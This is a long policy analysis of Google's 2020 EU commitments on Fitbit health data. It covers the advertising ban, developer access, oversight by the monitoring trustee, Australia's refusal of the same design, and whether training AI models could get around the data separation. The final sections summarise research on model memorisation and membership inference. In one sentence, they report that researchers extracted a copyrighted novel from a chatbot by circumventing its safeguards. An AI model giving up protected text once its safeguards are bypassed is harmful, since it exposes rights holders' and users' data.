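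When the Commission consulted the market on this promise in autumn 2020, several companies replied that a fixed list would be outdated long before the ten years were up. They also feared that Google would leave the listed functions in the open-source part of Android and put all improvements into its proprietary layer. Google answered with paragraph 12, which forbids it to withhold from watchmakers any Android function, open-source or proprietary, that it makes generally available to other app developers. Google knew of no Android API that only watchmakers used, so the Commission reasoned that Google could not degrade an API for watches without hurting other developers who relied on it (recital 989). The design is clever because nobody has to predict which functions watches will need in 2029.

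The API commitment does not cover functions that Google offers to no outside developer. Paragraph 14 lets Google develop features that work only with its own watches, as long as they do not interfere with the APIs that rivals use. The Commission's example was a built-in Google Assistant (recital 998). Google also does not have to license its own apps to other watchmakers. Google should therefore not make a Garmin watch work worse with an Android phone, but it may add features to its own watches that Garmin cannot copy.

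Under paragraph 13, Google may not single out rival watchmakers' apps for warnings or error messages, or use access to its app store as leverage, for instance by demanding a watchmaker's health data in return. Google is not responsible if a phone maker such as Samsung causes such problems (paragraph 15).

### One heart-rate reading

Suppose a woman in Lyon goes for a run in December 2026, and her Fitbit records a pulse of 150.

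The watch sends the reading to the Google Health app, formerly the Fitbit app. According to Google's developer documentation, Fitbit devices synchronise only with that app. The reading comes from a sensor on a Fitbit device and concerns an identifiable person in Europe, so it is Measured Body Data.

A few years earlier, she could have kept her reading in a Fitbit Account. *Google Health no longer lets users log in with Fitbit* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google has ended that option and is deleting data that users did not move to a Google Account. Her reading therefore goes into the Access Restricted Data Store. An engineer improving Google's heart-rate software can get approval to see it, but someone who works in the advertising business cannot.

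The Google Health app can use the reading to draw a graph of her run or work out her resting heart rate. Both are health functions, so paragraph 5 gives her no choice about them. The app also has an AI coach that runs on Google's Gemini models. Google's *FAQs on privacy* (2026) state that the coach uses people's health data only if they opt in. Paragraph 5 does not require Google to ask, because the coach is a health service. The commitments have no separate rule for training AI models on such readings.

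YouTube may use a Fitbit user's pulse only if she has agreed to it. It could then suggest a gentler workout video, but would have to keep any copy of the reading in the restricted store or a temporary log. Google may not use the reading to choose the ad that plays before the video, even with her consent. It may still show her an ad for running shoes because she searched for them.

It is less clear whether the commitments cover Google's own marketing. Their definition of Google Ads covers search advertising, display advertising and the placing of ads for others. An email to a Fitbit owner about a new Fitbit does not obviously fall under any of these. Google says it personalises some promotions, such as notices of device sales, according to how people use their devices and its health services.

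If the runner connects Strava to her account, Google must give Strava the reading free of charge. Strava can show it to her next to the map of her route, but may not use it to personalise ads. If Google deliberately sent the reading to another company in order to get it back for advertising, it would still be Measured Body Data under Annex A, and Google still could not use it for ads.

The advertising ban and the choice about YouTube would not apply to a runner in Boston. Strava would still be entitled to her reading if she consented, because the Web API promise covers Google's and Fitbit's users worldwide, as long as the app is also available in Europe.

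### How the text changed between July and November

Google revised its first offer twice in less than four months. The main differences are these:

| | 13 July 2020 | 28 September 2020 | 4 November 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices under the advertising ban | Wrist-worn devices available for purchase | Also clips, scales, discontinued models and devices given out by employers or insurers | Same |
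| Data under the advertising ban | Sensor readings, data derived from them, and location | Also data that users type in | Same, with clearer definitions |
| Length of the advertising ban | 5 years | 10 years | 10 years, with a possible extension of up to 10 more |
| Choice about other Google services | None | None | Every European user |
| Web API | No promise | 5 years, European users' data | 10 years, users worldwide, update mechanism |
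| Android | No promise | 10 years, fixed list of functions | 10 years, longer list, equal treatment with other app developers |

The Web API promise changed because the Commission thought that start-ups would need more than five years to collect enough data of their own, although large health companies might be able to do so in that time (recital 982). The Commission extended the promise to users outside Europe because a European developer can learn from the heart rates of people in similar conditions elsewhere, and because digital health was likely to become a global market (recital 981).

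The wording of the advertising ban also became stricter. The July offer barred use "for" Google Ads (recital 859), while the final text bars use "in or for" Google Ads. The July offer already mentioned data derived from sensor readings, but the Commission found it unclear whether this included every inference (recital 889).

In July, respondents complained that Google's staff could use the data for too many purposes, and the Commission agreed that the description was too broad (recitals 880 and 891). The final text has the same list of purposes, from engineering to "enhancement work", with an added reminder that advertising is excluded. Instead of narrowing the list, Google committed to keeping detailed records of who has access and why. The Commission had also noted that nothing stopped staff from copying the data for other purposes. The final text still does not expressly ban copying, though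 a copy that Google Ads could use would breach Data Separation.

The Commission turned down several other demands. Some companies wanted a list of permitted uses, with everything else forbidden. Others wanted the annex to list only the data that Google could use for advertising, so that any new type would be protected automatically. The Commission replied that nobody could foresee which types of data would matter in future, and that the trustee would keep the list up to date (recital 970). But that uncertainty is a reason to protect new types automatically, as the companies proposed. In practice the difference may be small, because the definition protects any data that fits it, even if the annex does not yet list it.

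The Commission saw no need to protect payment and account data, which Google already had for millions of people (recital 968). It also refused to give developers the same access to Fitbit's data as Google, because that would leave them better off than without the merger (recital 976). It rejected as disproportionate a specific rule against algorithm contamination, in which protected data influences advertising indirectly through other algorithms (recital 972).

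### Whose data, and which data

Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's Executive Vice-President for competition policy, said in its press release that the commitments would keep digital health "open and competitive". That depends mostly on the Web API promise. The advertising ban has a narrower purpose, and the definitions limit it in several ways.

The ban protects only people in the European Economic Area, which for this purpose includes the United Kingdom. Users are covered if their account information places them there, or if they have used the health app from an internet address there for more than 30 days in a row. The Commission considered this sufficient because advertising markets are generally national or follow language borders (recital 971). Google has said publicly, without a geographical limit, that it does not use Fitbit users' health data for ads, but the commitments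 do not make that statement binding for people outside this area.

The ban also covers only data about identifiable people. Several respondents wanted it to cover aggregated data, such as average heart rates by age and town. The Commission answered that Google Ads could not produce such averages without access to the individual readings (recital 966). But another part of Google could produce them. If Google's health researchers compiled the averages to help the advertising business, they would be using protected data "for" Google Ads, which paragraph 1 forbids. If they compiled them for a scientific article, the advertising business could apparently read the article like anyone else. The Commission also argued, more convincingly, that averages would improve the targeting of individuals only slightly and that rivals could get similar ones from other makers of wearables.

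The ban is also limited to certain devices. It covers Fitbit's clips and all current and future consumer scales and wrist-worn devices from Google or Fitbit. It covers other devices only if Fitbit had made them or was developing them in December 2020. A respondent had pointed out that connected rings already collected health data (recital 911). If Google launched a new ring today, the ban would not seem to cover its heart-rate readings, although it would cover the same readings from a watch.

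People can now also import readings from other companies' devices and apps into Google Health and connect the records kept by their doctor. This data does not appear to be Measured Body Data, because it does not come from a Fitbit or Google sensor and nobody types it in. That limit was reasonable in 2020, when the Commission was concerned with what Google would gain by buying Fitbit. But the app now holds much more than Fitbit's own data, and its users probably do not know that the binding promise covers only part of it.

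Finally, paragraph 35 lets Google depart from any of its promises in order to comply with the law, deal with fraud and security problems, protect people from harm or "improve user privacy or security". The last exception could matter most for outside developers, since Google could restrict their access and claim that doing so improves privacy.

### Until December 2030

The promises took effect on 17 December 2020, when the Commission adopted its decision, and last ten years (paragraphs 36 and 37), until 17 December 2030. Google can ask the Commission to waive or change them earlier, but only in exceptional circumstances and with a report from the trustee (paragraph 39).

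Under paragraph 38, the Commission may extend paragraphs 1 to 4 by up to ten years. It must decide during the final year, which begins in December 2029, and justify the need for an extension. The merger decision describes this as an option if, among other relevant factors, online advertising has not become more competitive by then, and it rejects an unlimited ban as disproportionate (recital 967).

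The Commission can extend only the advertising ban, which could then last until 2040. Google's promises to health apps and rival watchmakers end in 2030, as does its promise to let Europeans refuse the use of their data by YouTube or Maps. After that, users who object to such use will have to rely on privacy law and other rules, such as the EU's Digital Markets Act.

Annex A also has no provision for the data Google has collected by the end date. Google keeps people's exercise and sleep data until they delete it or leave the service. Unless the Commission extends the ban, the commitments will no longer prevent Google from using the Lyon runner's 2026 pulse data to choose the ads she sees in 2031.

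## Who checks the promises, and have they held since 2021?

Google pays an outside Monitoring Trustee to check that it keeps its promises and report to the European Commission. The Commission approved the London branch of ING Bank, a Dutch bank, as trustee on 13 January 2021, the day before Google closed the purchase, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.9660*. No authority appears to have found a breach since then. But outsiders cannot read the trustee's reports, and some of the biggest changes to Fitbit have been in areas where the commitments leave Google considerable freedom.

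### What the trustee does

The trustee that inspects Google's databases is a bank, which is a surprising choice. The trustee must have experience of cybersecurity, data governance, algorithms and APIs (Annex A, paragraph 17), but it may get this from a technical expert, whom it must appoint at Google's expense (paragraph 28). Google may reject a candidate on reasonable grounds, but the Commission can overrule it. The Commission's notice names the bank but not the expert, whose skill probably matters more to the audits.

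Google had four weeks from the decision to propose a trustee. If the Commission had rejected Google's first and second proposals, it would have chosen one itself (paragraphs 19 to 22). Google cannot replace the trustee without the Commission's approval, and only the Commission can release the trustee from its duties at the end (paragraphs 31 and 33). These rules protect the trustee fairly well against pressure from Google, but it still faces a milder pressure because a trustee that wants more work of this kind needs merging companies to propose it.

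The trustee has access to any Google records, staff, premises and technical information it reasonably needs, except legally privileged documents (paragraph 25). Twice a year it must audit Google against a list of minimum audit points. Google's *Undertaking to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), which follows the European text almost word for word, lists eight such points.

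Three points concern people. Everyone in the access logs must have an approval record, the record must give a reason unrelated to advertising, and nobody may have been in a reporting line to Google Ads when they opened the data. Four points concern Google's services. Each service in the logs needs its own record, a reason unrelated to advertising and an adequate plan for keeping the data separate, and no advertising service may appear in the logs. The last point is whether any Google service has been drawing Fitbit data through the Web API without the right paperwork.

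If an engineer opens the restricted store on 3 March to improve Fitbit's sleep scores, her name and the date go into the log. The trustee looks for her approval record, reads the reason and can ask for her chain of managers up to Google's chief executive, taken directly from the personnel system. The audit should expose a problem if she has no record or if one of those managers runs an advertising team. It should not flag her for moving to the advertising business in April, because only her position on 3 March counts. The logs would look the same if she had used her approved access to help a friend in advertising.

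The audit points are therefore better at catching people who should not have had access than people who misused it. They also depend on logs that Google produces. The trustee must assess how Google generates these logs (paragraph 24), an important safeguard because a complete set of approvals proves little if some visits are not logged. The audit points do not cover what an algorithm may have learned from the data.

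All eight points concern the separation of data from advertising. They do not cover whether European users get a real choice about YouTube or Maps, whether developers receive the data they are entitled to, or whether rival watches work properly with Android. The trustee must monitor those promises too, and its first report had to include a plan for that work.

The trustee reports to the Commission within fifteen working days of the end of each six-month period, and Google receives a non-confidential copy at the same time. If the trustee concludes on reasonable grounds that Google has broken a promise, it must report this promptly. There should be about twenty regular reports over ten years, and eleven should have reached the Commission by now.

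The trustee may also share its reports with the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises Google's compliance with the GDPR. The DPC must first confirm in writing that it will protect confidential information (paragraph 26). The commitments do not require the trustee to share its reports or give the DPC a right to demand them. The trustee may not pass confidential information to anyone except the DPC, the Commission and its technical expert (paragraph 29).

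### Arbitration for developers and watchmakers

Health apps and rival watchmakers can also act on their own to enforce Google's promises to them. Under paragraph 7, Google may suspend a developer's access as soon as it reasonably believes the developer has broken the rules, and then has 14 days to tell the trustee why. A developer that disagrees can use the fast-track procedure in Annex 5.

The developer first complains in writing to Google and the trustee. It then has up to fifteen working days to settle the matter with Google, while the trustee has eight working days to propose a solution. If the two sides fail to agree, the developer has another twenty working days to take the case to the International Chamber of Commerce, which administers private arbitration. Google must answer within ten working days. Each side then names an arbitrator, and those two have five working days to choose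 a third. The developer can ask for a single arbitrator instead, and the International Chamber of Commerce chooses that person if the two sides cannot agree.

The developer can ask for a preliminary ruling, which applies immediately. The arbitrators must give it within a month of being confirmed, so a developer that goes to arbitration as soon as the talks fail could have that ruling about two and a half months after its first complaint. The final award should normally come within six months of the arbitrators' confirmation.

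Once a complainant produces evidence that on its face shows a violation, the arbitrators must decide in its favour unless Google can produce evidence to the contrary. This helps a small company that cannot see inside Google's systems. But the proceedings take place in London, the arbitrators decide who pays the costs, and a start-up that depends on Fitbit's data may struggle to survive even ten weeks without it.

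The Commission can follow each arbitration and submit its views. If the two sides disagree about what a commitment means, the arbitrators may ask the Commission for its interpretation and must accept it.

Under paragraph 34, a watchmaker can complain of any failure to keep the Android promises, but a developer can complain only that Google "denied or revoked its access". A developer whose connection becomes slow or unreliable may therefore have no case. Fitbit users cannot use this procedure. A user who suspects that YouTube has accessed her heart-rate data without permission can write to the trustee but cannot start arbitration.

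### What a breach could cost Google

Google's promises about advertising, the Web API and Android are conditions of the clearance, while the rules about the trustee and arbitration are obligations (recital 1014 of the European Commission's decision). If Google breaks a condition, the clearance no longer applies. If it breaks an obligation, the Commission may revoke the clearance. In either case Google may also face fines and periodic penalty payments, which mount up until it complies (recital 1013).

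The distinction between conditions and obligations suits the sale of a business better than a promise about conduct. Recital 1013 describes a condition as the measure that changes the structure of the market, such as a divestiture, and an obligation as a step towards it. A sale either happens or does not, whereas Google's conditions apply every day for ten years to thousands of employees and many services. If the conditions are read literally, storing a single table of heart rates in the wrong place could end the clearance years after the purchase closed.

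EU merger law allows the Commission to order the reversal of a merger if a condition is breached, but it is unlikely to do so over a small lapse. Google has also folded Fitbit's accounts into its own, so it would be hard to recreate the company that it bought. A fine is more realistic. The maximum is 10% of worldwide turnover, or about €14.5 billion on the turnover of €144.6 billion that the Commission used in 2020. That is a strong deterrent only if the trustee is likely to discover a breach.

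### Why Australia refused the same design

The ACCC considered almost the same promises as the Commission, with the same kind of trustee, audits and arbitration, and rejected them. In *Consultation begins on proposed Google Fitbit undertaking* (2020), it asked industry and consumers whether the undertaking would be effective and enforceable over the long term, and gave them from 30 November to 9 December to reply.

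In November 2019 Rod Sims, then the ACCC's chair, called it a "stretch to believe" that any commitment from Google about Fitbit's data would still be in place five years later (MLex, 2019). He pointed to the gap between what digital platforms had said they would do with data and what they later did. Google had not yet offered anything enforceable when he said this. Its European commitments have now been in force for almost six years, though that does not establish whether Google has kept them.

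When the ACCC rejected the undertaking on 22 December 2020, Sims doubted that anyone in Australia could effectively check and enforce a promise about conduct over so many years in a complicated, fast-changing industry. He acknowledged that Australia was a smaller jurisdiction and accounted for a relatively small part of both companies' business.

The argument about monitoring is weaker than it appears, because the Australian trustee would have examined much the same logs as the European one, and Japan dealt with the problem by approving the European trustee. Enforcement is a more serious problem, since the ACCC would have had to take Google, a foreign company, to court over its internal technical arrangements.

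The ACCC also feared that Google would restrict rival watches' access to services such as Google Maps, and that Google could become the default supplier of operating systems for wearables other than Apple's. The undertaking would not have fully resolved these concerns even if Google had kept it perfectly, because Google had not promised to license its own apps to other watchmakers.

But Google went ahead with the deal even though the ACCC had refused the undertaking. It closed the purchase before the ACCC's new decision date of 25 March 2021, while the regulator was considering its legal options. The ACCC's review then became an enforcement investigation, but to win a case it would have had to persuade the Federal Court that the deal was likely to lessen competition substantially. It seems not to have brought a case. The merger pages of the 2021–22 annual report by the ACCC and the Australian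 Energy Regulator do not mention Fitbit, although they record that the ACCC began investigating 14 completed acquisitions that year.

The same pages describe a case that went differently. In October 2021 Virtus, a fertility treatment provider, told the ACCC that it would complete its purchase of a rival within a week, before the review was over. The ACCC obtained a court injunction, and Virtus abandoned the deal in December. Virtus and its rival competed directly for patients in the same cities, so the harm was much easier to explain to a judge than the one the ACCC feared from Google and Fitbit.

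Australians ended up with fewer binding protections than Europeans. The European promise to health apps covers them, because it applies to users worldwide, but the European advertising ban does not. The ACCC's refusal may have been right on the merits, but the ACCC had no power to hold up the deal, so Google was free to close it with no Australian conditions.

Australia has since changed its law. In an August 2021 ACCC speech, *Protecting and promoting competition in Australia*, Sims called for a system in which firms must notify larger deals and wait for clearance. He added that some remedies the ACCC had accepted were "a poor alternative to preventing the acquisition outright". The ACCC's *Merger Reform* (2024), a submission to the government, said that firms completed deals, or threatened to, before the ACCC had finished its reviews, and that in global deals they gave priority to countries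 where they had to wait. A mandatory system with a waiting requirement has applied since 1 January 2026, as the Australian Government's *Merger Reform* set out. If Google bought a company like Fitbit today and the deal met the thresholds, it could not close while the ACCC was still deciding.

### What has happened to Fitbit since

When Google closed the purchase, its head of devices, Rick Osterloh, said that the deal had "always been about devices, not data", as ITPro reported. There is little public evidence of how Google has treated the data since then. No trustee report, arbitration award or finding of breach appears to be public, and the Commission does not seem to have published an evaluation of the commitments. Annex A does not require the Commission to publish the trustee's reports. The Commission may publish a non-confidential version of an arbitration award, but the proceedings are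 private.

The public silence is consistent with Google having kept every promise, but also with the trustee having found minor faults that Google then corrected, since paragraph 24 lets the trustee propose such corrections directly to Google. A serious breach would be harder to keep secret, because a decision to fine Google would normally become public.

**The move to Google Accounts.** Google announced in 2022 that Fitbit users would have to move to Google Accounts. From 2023 people setting up a new Fitbit needed one, and in 2026 Google ended the old log-in. People who still use the service have therefore lost the complete separation from Google's datasets that paragraph 3 gave to Fitbit Accounts. Their data is now in the restricted store, which depends entirely on permissions inside Google, and therefore on the audits.

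Paragraph 3 does not oblige Google to keep Fitbit Accounts open, so closing them does not appear to break the commitments. But people who had bought a Fitbit partly because it was not a Google product had to accept a Google Account or lose their records. Paragraph 5 guarantees users a choice about whether other Google services may use their data, but only those who accepted a Google Account have that choice.

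In August 2023 noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, filed complaints against Fitbit in Austria, Italy and the Netherlands. It alleged that Fitbit required new users to agree to have their data transferred outside the EU, and let them withdraw consent only by deleting their accounts. No decision on the complaints appears to be public.

Even a decision in noyb's favour would not prove a breach of the commitments, because none of them restricts data transfers abroad. Paragraph 6 also keeps the promise about user choice separate from privacy law. However, the complaints raise doubts about how freely Fitbit's users consented, and the commitments often rely on consent, for example when health apps receive data under paragraph 7. A privacy authority that found a fault could tell the Commission, but Annex A provides for information to pass only from the trustee to the DPC.

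In 2026 Google replaced the Fitbit app with Google Health and its AI coach. The commitments, including the advertising ban in paragraph 1, still apply because Annex A defines a health and fitness app by what it does, and the definition of protected location data expressly includes replacements and successors. The ban should also cover a score that the coach works out from someone's sleep and pulse, because derived data has the same protection as the original readings.

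Conversations with the coach are harder to classify. If a user types in her weight, the number is Measured Body Data because she entered it through a health app. If she writes that she is worried about her mother's heart condition, the message probably falls outside the definition, which covers data that "measures and tracks" the user's own condition, although an advertiser might find it just as useful.

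Because paragraph 5 does not cover the coach, European users would have to rely on the GDPR if Google stopped asking them to opt in. Paragraph 3 still applies, so the coach needs approved access to the restricted store, a stated reason and a plan for deleting whatever it copies.

Google's partnership with Flo Health, which makes a period-tracking app, involves both the definition of Measured Body Data and the promise to developers in paragraph 7. Menstrual dates that a woman types into Google Health are protected, but dates imported from Flo's app, like other imported data, would not seem to be. Fitbit did not share menstrual data with developers in 2020. Unless the update mechanism has since added it, Google can share this data with a partner of its choice, and competing period trackers cannot demand the same access under paragraph 7.

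Google has also been moving developers from the Fitbit Web API to a successor, the Google Health API. Paragraph 8 allows this because it lets Google provide access through the old interface for people with a Fitbit Account and through a Google interface for people with a Google Account. The end of Fitbit Accounts left only the Google interface. The replacement must offer "substantially similar or increased functionality", and access must remain free.

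The move may still leave developers with less warning of new rules. Google must normally give the trustee ten days' notice of new developer terms, including the terms of service for the Google interface, but not of changes to the separate policy on how developers may use people's data. It only has to give the trustee a list every six months of the changes it has already made to that policy, so a health app could have to comply with a stricter policy for months before the trustee learned of it. If the app lost its access as a result, it could go to arbitration and argue that the change was inconsistent with the spirit of Google's promise.

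## Does keeping data out of advertising keep it out of AI models?

Google may not use Fitbit's readings for advertising, but it may train other algorithms on them, and those algorithms could later affect which ads people see. The European Commission expected this effect, called algorithm contamination, to be tiny and did not ask for a rule against it. That view was defensible for the algorithms Google described at the time, but it is much harder to defend for general-purpose AI models, which a company can train once and then use in many products.

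### The reasoning in recital 972

Recital 972 distinguishes "Ads signals" from "organic signals", where a signal is information that an algorithm uses to make a choice. The ban stops Google from giving Fitbit data to the systems that select ads, so the data could influence advertising only through other services. Suppose a runner lets YouTube use her pulse data. If YouTube then recommends more running videos and the advertising system records which ones she watches, her pulse has influenced her ads even though the advertising system never received it.

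Google estimated the size of this effect from the average weight of such signals, using YouTube as an example. The European Commission called the estimate conservative and accepted it. The published decision leaves out the percentage, so outsiders cannot judge how small the effect was. Google also argued that preventing the effect would be extremely burdensome and prone to error, and the Commission concluded that a specific commitment would be disproportionate. It added that users would have to consent before other Google services could use their data.

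This method is reasonable for a system that gives each signal its own weight, since a small weight for heart rate means a small effect. But the figure came from Google, and the recital mentions no independent check. The choice users get under paragraph 5 also does not cover Google's health services.

The recital also fits poorly with the Commission's theory of harm. In recital 455, the Commission had worried that Google might use Fitbit's data to draw conclusions about far more people than Fitbit's users. An algorithm trained on the data could do that, but Google's estimate seems to count only signals from Fitbit users.

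A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, has no separate weight for heart rate that Google could look up. Google could still reply that Fitbit's readings would be a tiny share of the model's training data, but whether that is reassuring depends on how training works.

### What training does to a reading

A database stores the runner's pulse of 150 in a row next to her account number, and Google can block access to that row, move it or delete it. A trained model consists of numbers called weights or parameters, billions of them in a large model, and has no such rows. Training adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of examples to improve the model's predictions.

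Suppose a model has a single weight, its guess at a person's pulse. The guess starts at 140 and moves a tenth of the way towards the true value after each example. A runner's reading of 150 moves it to 141, and someone else's reading of 130 then moves it to 139.9. If Google now deletes the runner's reading from its database, the weight stays at 139.9, but a model trained without her reading would be at 139. Subtracting the 1 that her reading added would give 138.9, because the second adjustment depended on the first. To get 139, Google has to train the model again without her reading.

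Developers also use existing models to make new ones. In fine-tuning, a developer starts with a trained model's weights and trains them further on a smaller set of examples. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the output of a teacher model, and the student may never be trained on the teacher's data. If Google trained a health model on Fitbit readings and later cut off its access to the restricted store, the health model would keep what it had learned, as would any model Google had already fine-tuned or distilled from it.

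### Three models under Google's definitions

Annex A of the decision has no rule about training AI models, so a model's status depends on definitions written with databases in mind. The three examples here are hypothetical.

Annex A would let Google train a health coach on the sleep and pulse data of a million Fitbit users, as long as Google approves the coach's access to the restricted store. It is less clear whether the commitments restrict the finished coach, because Measured Body Data covers only data about identifiable people. If somebody could extract a user's pulse data from the coach's weights, the weights would arguably contain Measured Body Data, and Google would have to keep them in the restricted store or a temporary log. Otherwise, the definition would not cover the weights and Google could copy them anywhere.

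Google might then fine-tune a general model on 100,000 of the coach's answers, after removing everything about particular people. The general model never accesses the restricted store, so it does not appear in the logs that the Monitoring Trustee audits. If the advertising business later used the model to match ads to people, it would be hard to argue that Google was using Measured Body Data "in or for" Google Ads. That would be easier to argue if Google had tuned the model to improve its ads, because "for" covers a purpose. Otherwise, the decision gives Google a good defence. Annex A requires readers to interpret the commitments in light of the decision, and recital 972 shows that the Commission knew about indirect influence and chose not to forbid it.

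If an assistant shows ads picked by a separate system, the assistant may use a consenting user's pulse to answer her questions, while the ad system may not use it. But a chatbot's ad system would naturally choose ads based on the conversation. Once the assistant has told the user that her pulse reached 178 on yesterday's run, the conversation contains protected data, and Google would have to filter out that data before the ad system could read the conversation. A single model that both writes the answer and picks the ad falls under the definition of Google Ads and may not receive her pulse at all. If she types her pulse into the assistant instead of a health app, however, the number is not Measured Body Data, and the commitments do not stop the ad system from using it.

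### Looking for the data inside a model

Whether the coach's weights contain protected data depends largely on memorisation, in which a model stores a particular training example as well as learning general patterns from it. Researchers usually test for memorisation by extraction, giving the model the beginning of a training example and checking whether it produces the rest.

Models memorise only part of their training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates of between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, but these are averages for particular models and test methods, and the share can be far higher for individual works. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial chatbots in August and September 2025 by giving them the opening of a book and asking them to continue. Google's Gemini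 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 produced 70.3%, without the researchers circumventing any safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% once the researchers had circumvented its safeguards, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 only 4%. Most experiments across the eleven copyrighted books yielded 10% or less.

Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, such as a famous novel. One person's pulse reading from one morning appears only once, so an AI health coach would probably not recite it. Models trained on hospital records are a closer comparison. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) proposes tests for models trained on sequences of medical codes, including tests of whether a model reveals something about an individual patient or only reproduces general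 medical patterns. The risk depends on how much an attacker already knows about the patient. For example, a former partner who knows when the patient was in hospital could ask much more specific questions than a stranger.

A successful extraction does not prove that a model memorised the data, because a model that completes a resting pulse of 62, 63, 62 with another 63 may have guessed. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares how often a model reproduces its training data with how often it reproduces similar text that it has never seen. Given the start of Wikipedia passages, OLMo 2, an open model whose training data are public, correctly produced the next ten tokens (words or parts of words) for 7.54% of the passages from its training data. For comparable passages outside the training data, the rate was roughly 24% as high,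 so about that share of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability.

A trustee could copy this method by testing the coach on readings that Google had used and on similar ones collected after training ended. A positive result would be good evidence that the model had memorised protected data, but a negative result would show very little, because a model can store something that no prompt brings out. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised passages from some books even though the probability of its producing them was as low as 10⁻²⁷. A tester could never find such passages by asking questions, so the trustee would need the model's internal probabilities, which Google would probably have to supply under its duty to provide technical information.

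Membership inference is a different kind of test, meant to establish only whether a particular record was in the training data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters to find out how well the best tests work. For each test, they trained 128 reference models on different random halves of a dataset to learn how a model behaves with and without a given record. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the test scores a record from the training data higher than one that was not in it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has an AUC of 1.

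Under normal training conditions, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553, barely better than chance. For a small model, it rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the model trained on half as many examples but saw each one twice. To use this method on a large Google model, a trustee would have to ask Google to train 128 more models, and the answer would still often be wrong. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between the results of extraction and membership tests, so the two disagree about which records are at risk.

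### What a student model inherits

Fine-tuning a model on a small set of private records leaves clearer traces than training on the whole web. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) trained teachers on 5,500 examples treated as private, then distilled students on 5,500 different ones, using six distillation methods and three families of models. An attacker with access only to the student could still detect which private examples the teacher had seen, with an AUC between 0.64 and 0.83 depending on the method. Students also memorised 11.35% of the examples their teachers had memorised. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared 12 teacher–student pairs and found that students protected the training data less well than their teachers did.

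Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, found much less inheritance in a different setting. They trained a large teacher model on a million passages of web text, and two small models on the same passages, one with the teacher's guidance (the student) and one without. The teacher memorised 0.33% of the passages, the unguided small model 0.17% and the student 0.07%. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the unguided model had not, the student memorised only 18.

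Borkar and colleagues report that the student nevertheless recovered 78% of the teacher's advantage in predicting new text. That figure fits two of their three model families, but in the third, their results work out to only about a fifth. Because the student also saw the training passages, the experiment does not measure how much a student learns from a teacher's output alone.

The result of Borkar and colleagues is encouraging for privacy but less so for competition, because the Commission worried that Google's advertising would improve, and a student model can improve without containing anything a trustee could find. Google's definitions protect identifiable readings, but the commercial value may lie in general patterns, such as which habits go with poor sleep.

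Removing health content from a teacher model's output may not stop every influence either. In 2025 researchers described an effect called subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, instructed a teacher to love a certain animal, had it write 10,000 sequences of numbers and threw out any that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers. When the animal was a wolf, the share of the student's answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Because 10,000 examples is a very small set, this result is a reason to doubt that Fitbit's readings would have little influence on a model just because they made up a small share of its training data.

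But the effect was fragile. It fell to about 13% when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen during training, and it disappeared when they retrained all the weights instead of a small added part. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, though it can cross between different models if the questions cover a broad range. Google would be tuning one of its own models on the output of another, which could favour the effect. But a coach's answers would also contain health advice in plain words, and a student can learn from those without this effect.

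### Taking the data out again

If Google discovered that it had trained the wrong model on protected data, it could retrain the model without that data. A much cheaper but less thorough option would be machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen certain data.

Current unlearning methods are not reliable enough to replace retraining. The survey *SoK* (2025) concludes that a common family of methods, which in effect runs training backwards, tends to suppress knowledge without erasing it. The knowledge can return in response to hostile prompts or after harmless further training on other data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites studies in which models revealed supposedly forgotten information when testers rephrased or translated a question.

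Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, argue that further training easily reverses existing unlearning methods because they mostly change the dominant components of a model's internal representations. Their own method concentrates on minor components and resisted reversal substantially better on three datasets. That is progress, but withstanding the attacks tested does not establish that the information is gone.

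A company that keeps fine-tuning a model with new data might bring back what it had tried to remove. This routine maintenance is a more likely danger than an attack, since Google would have no reason to attack its own model.

### When a model counts as personal data

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, considered AI models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, which the Irish Data Protection Commission had requested. The EDPB's conclusions also matter for Google's commitments because Annex A takes its meaning of an "identifiable" person from data protection law.

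The EDPB accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal them (paragraph 31), so it does not regard every trained model as anonymous. It considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant for every person concerned, given all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use (paragraph 43). An authority may demand less testing of a model that only employees can access than of one open to the public (paragraph 46). This is a problem for the Fitbit commitments because the model that matters most could be an internal one that Google's advertising staff use.

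If a company has processed personal data unlawfully, an authority can impose a fine or order the company to erase part of the dataset. If erasing part is not possible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model (paragraph 114). The authority has to consider whether the order is proportionate, including whether it is technically and financially feasible, and may take into account that the company could retrain the model instead (paragraphs 114 and 116). The EDPB adds that a company deploying a model developed by someone else should check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully (paragraph 129). A buyer that takes over an AI firm's models would have the same duty.

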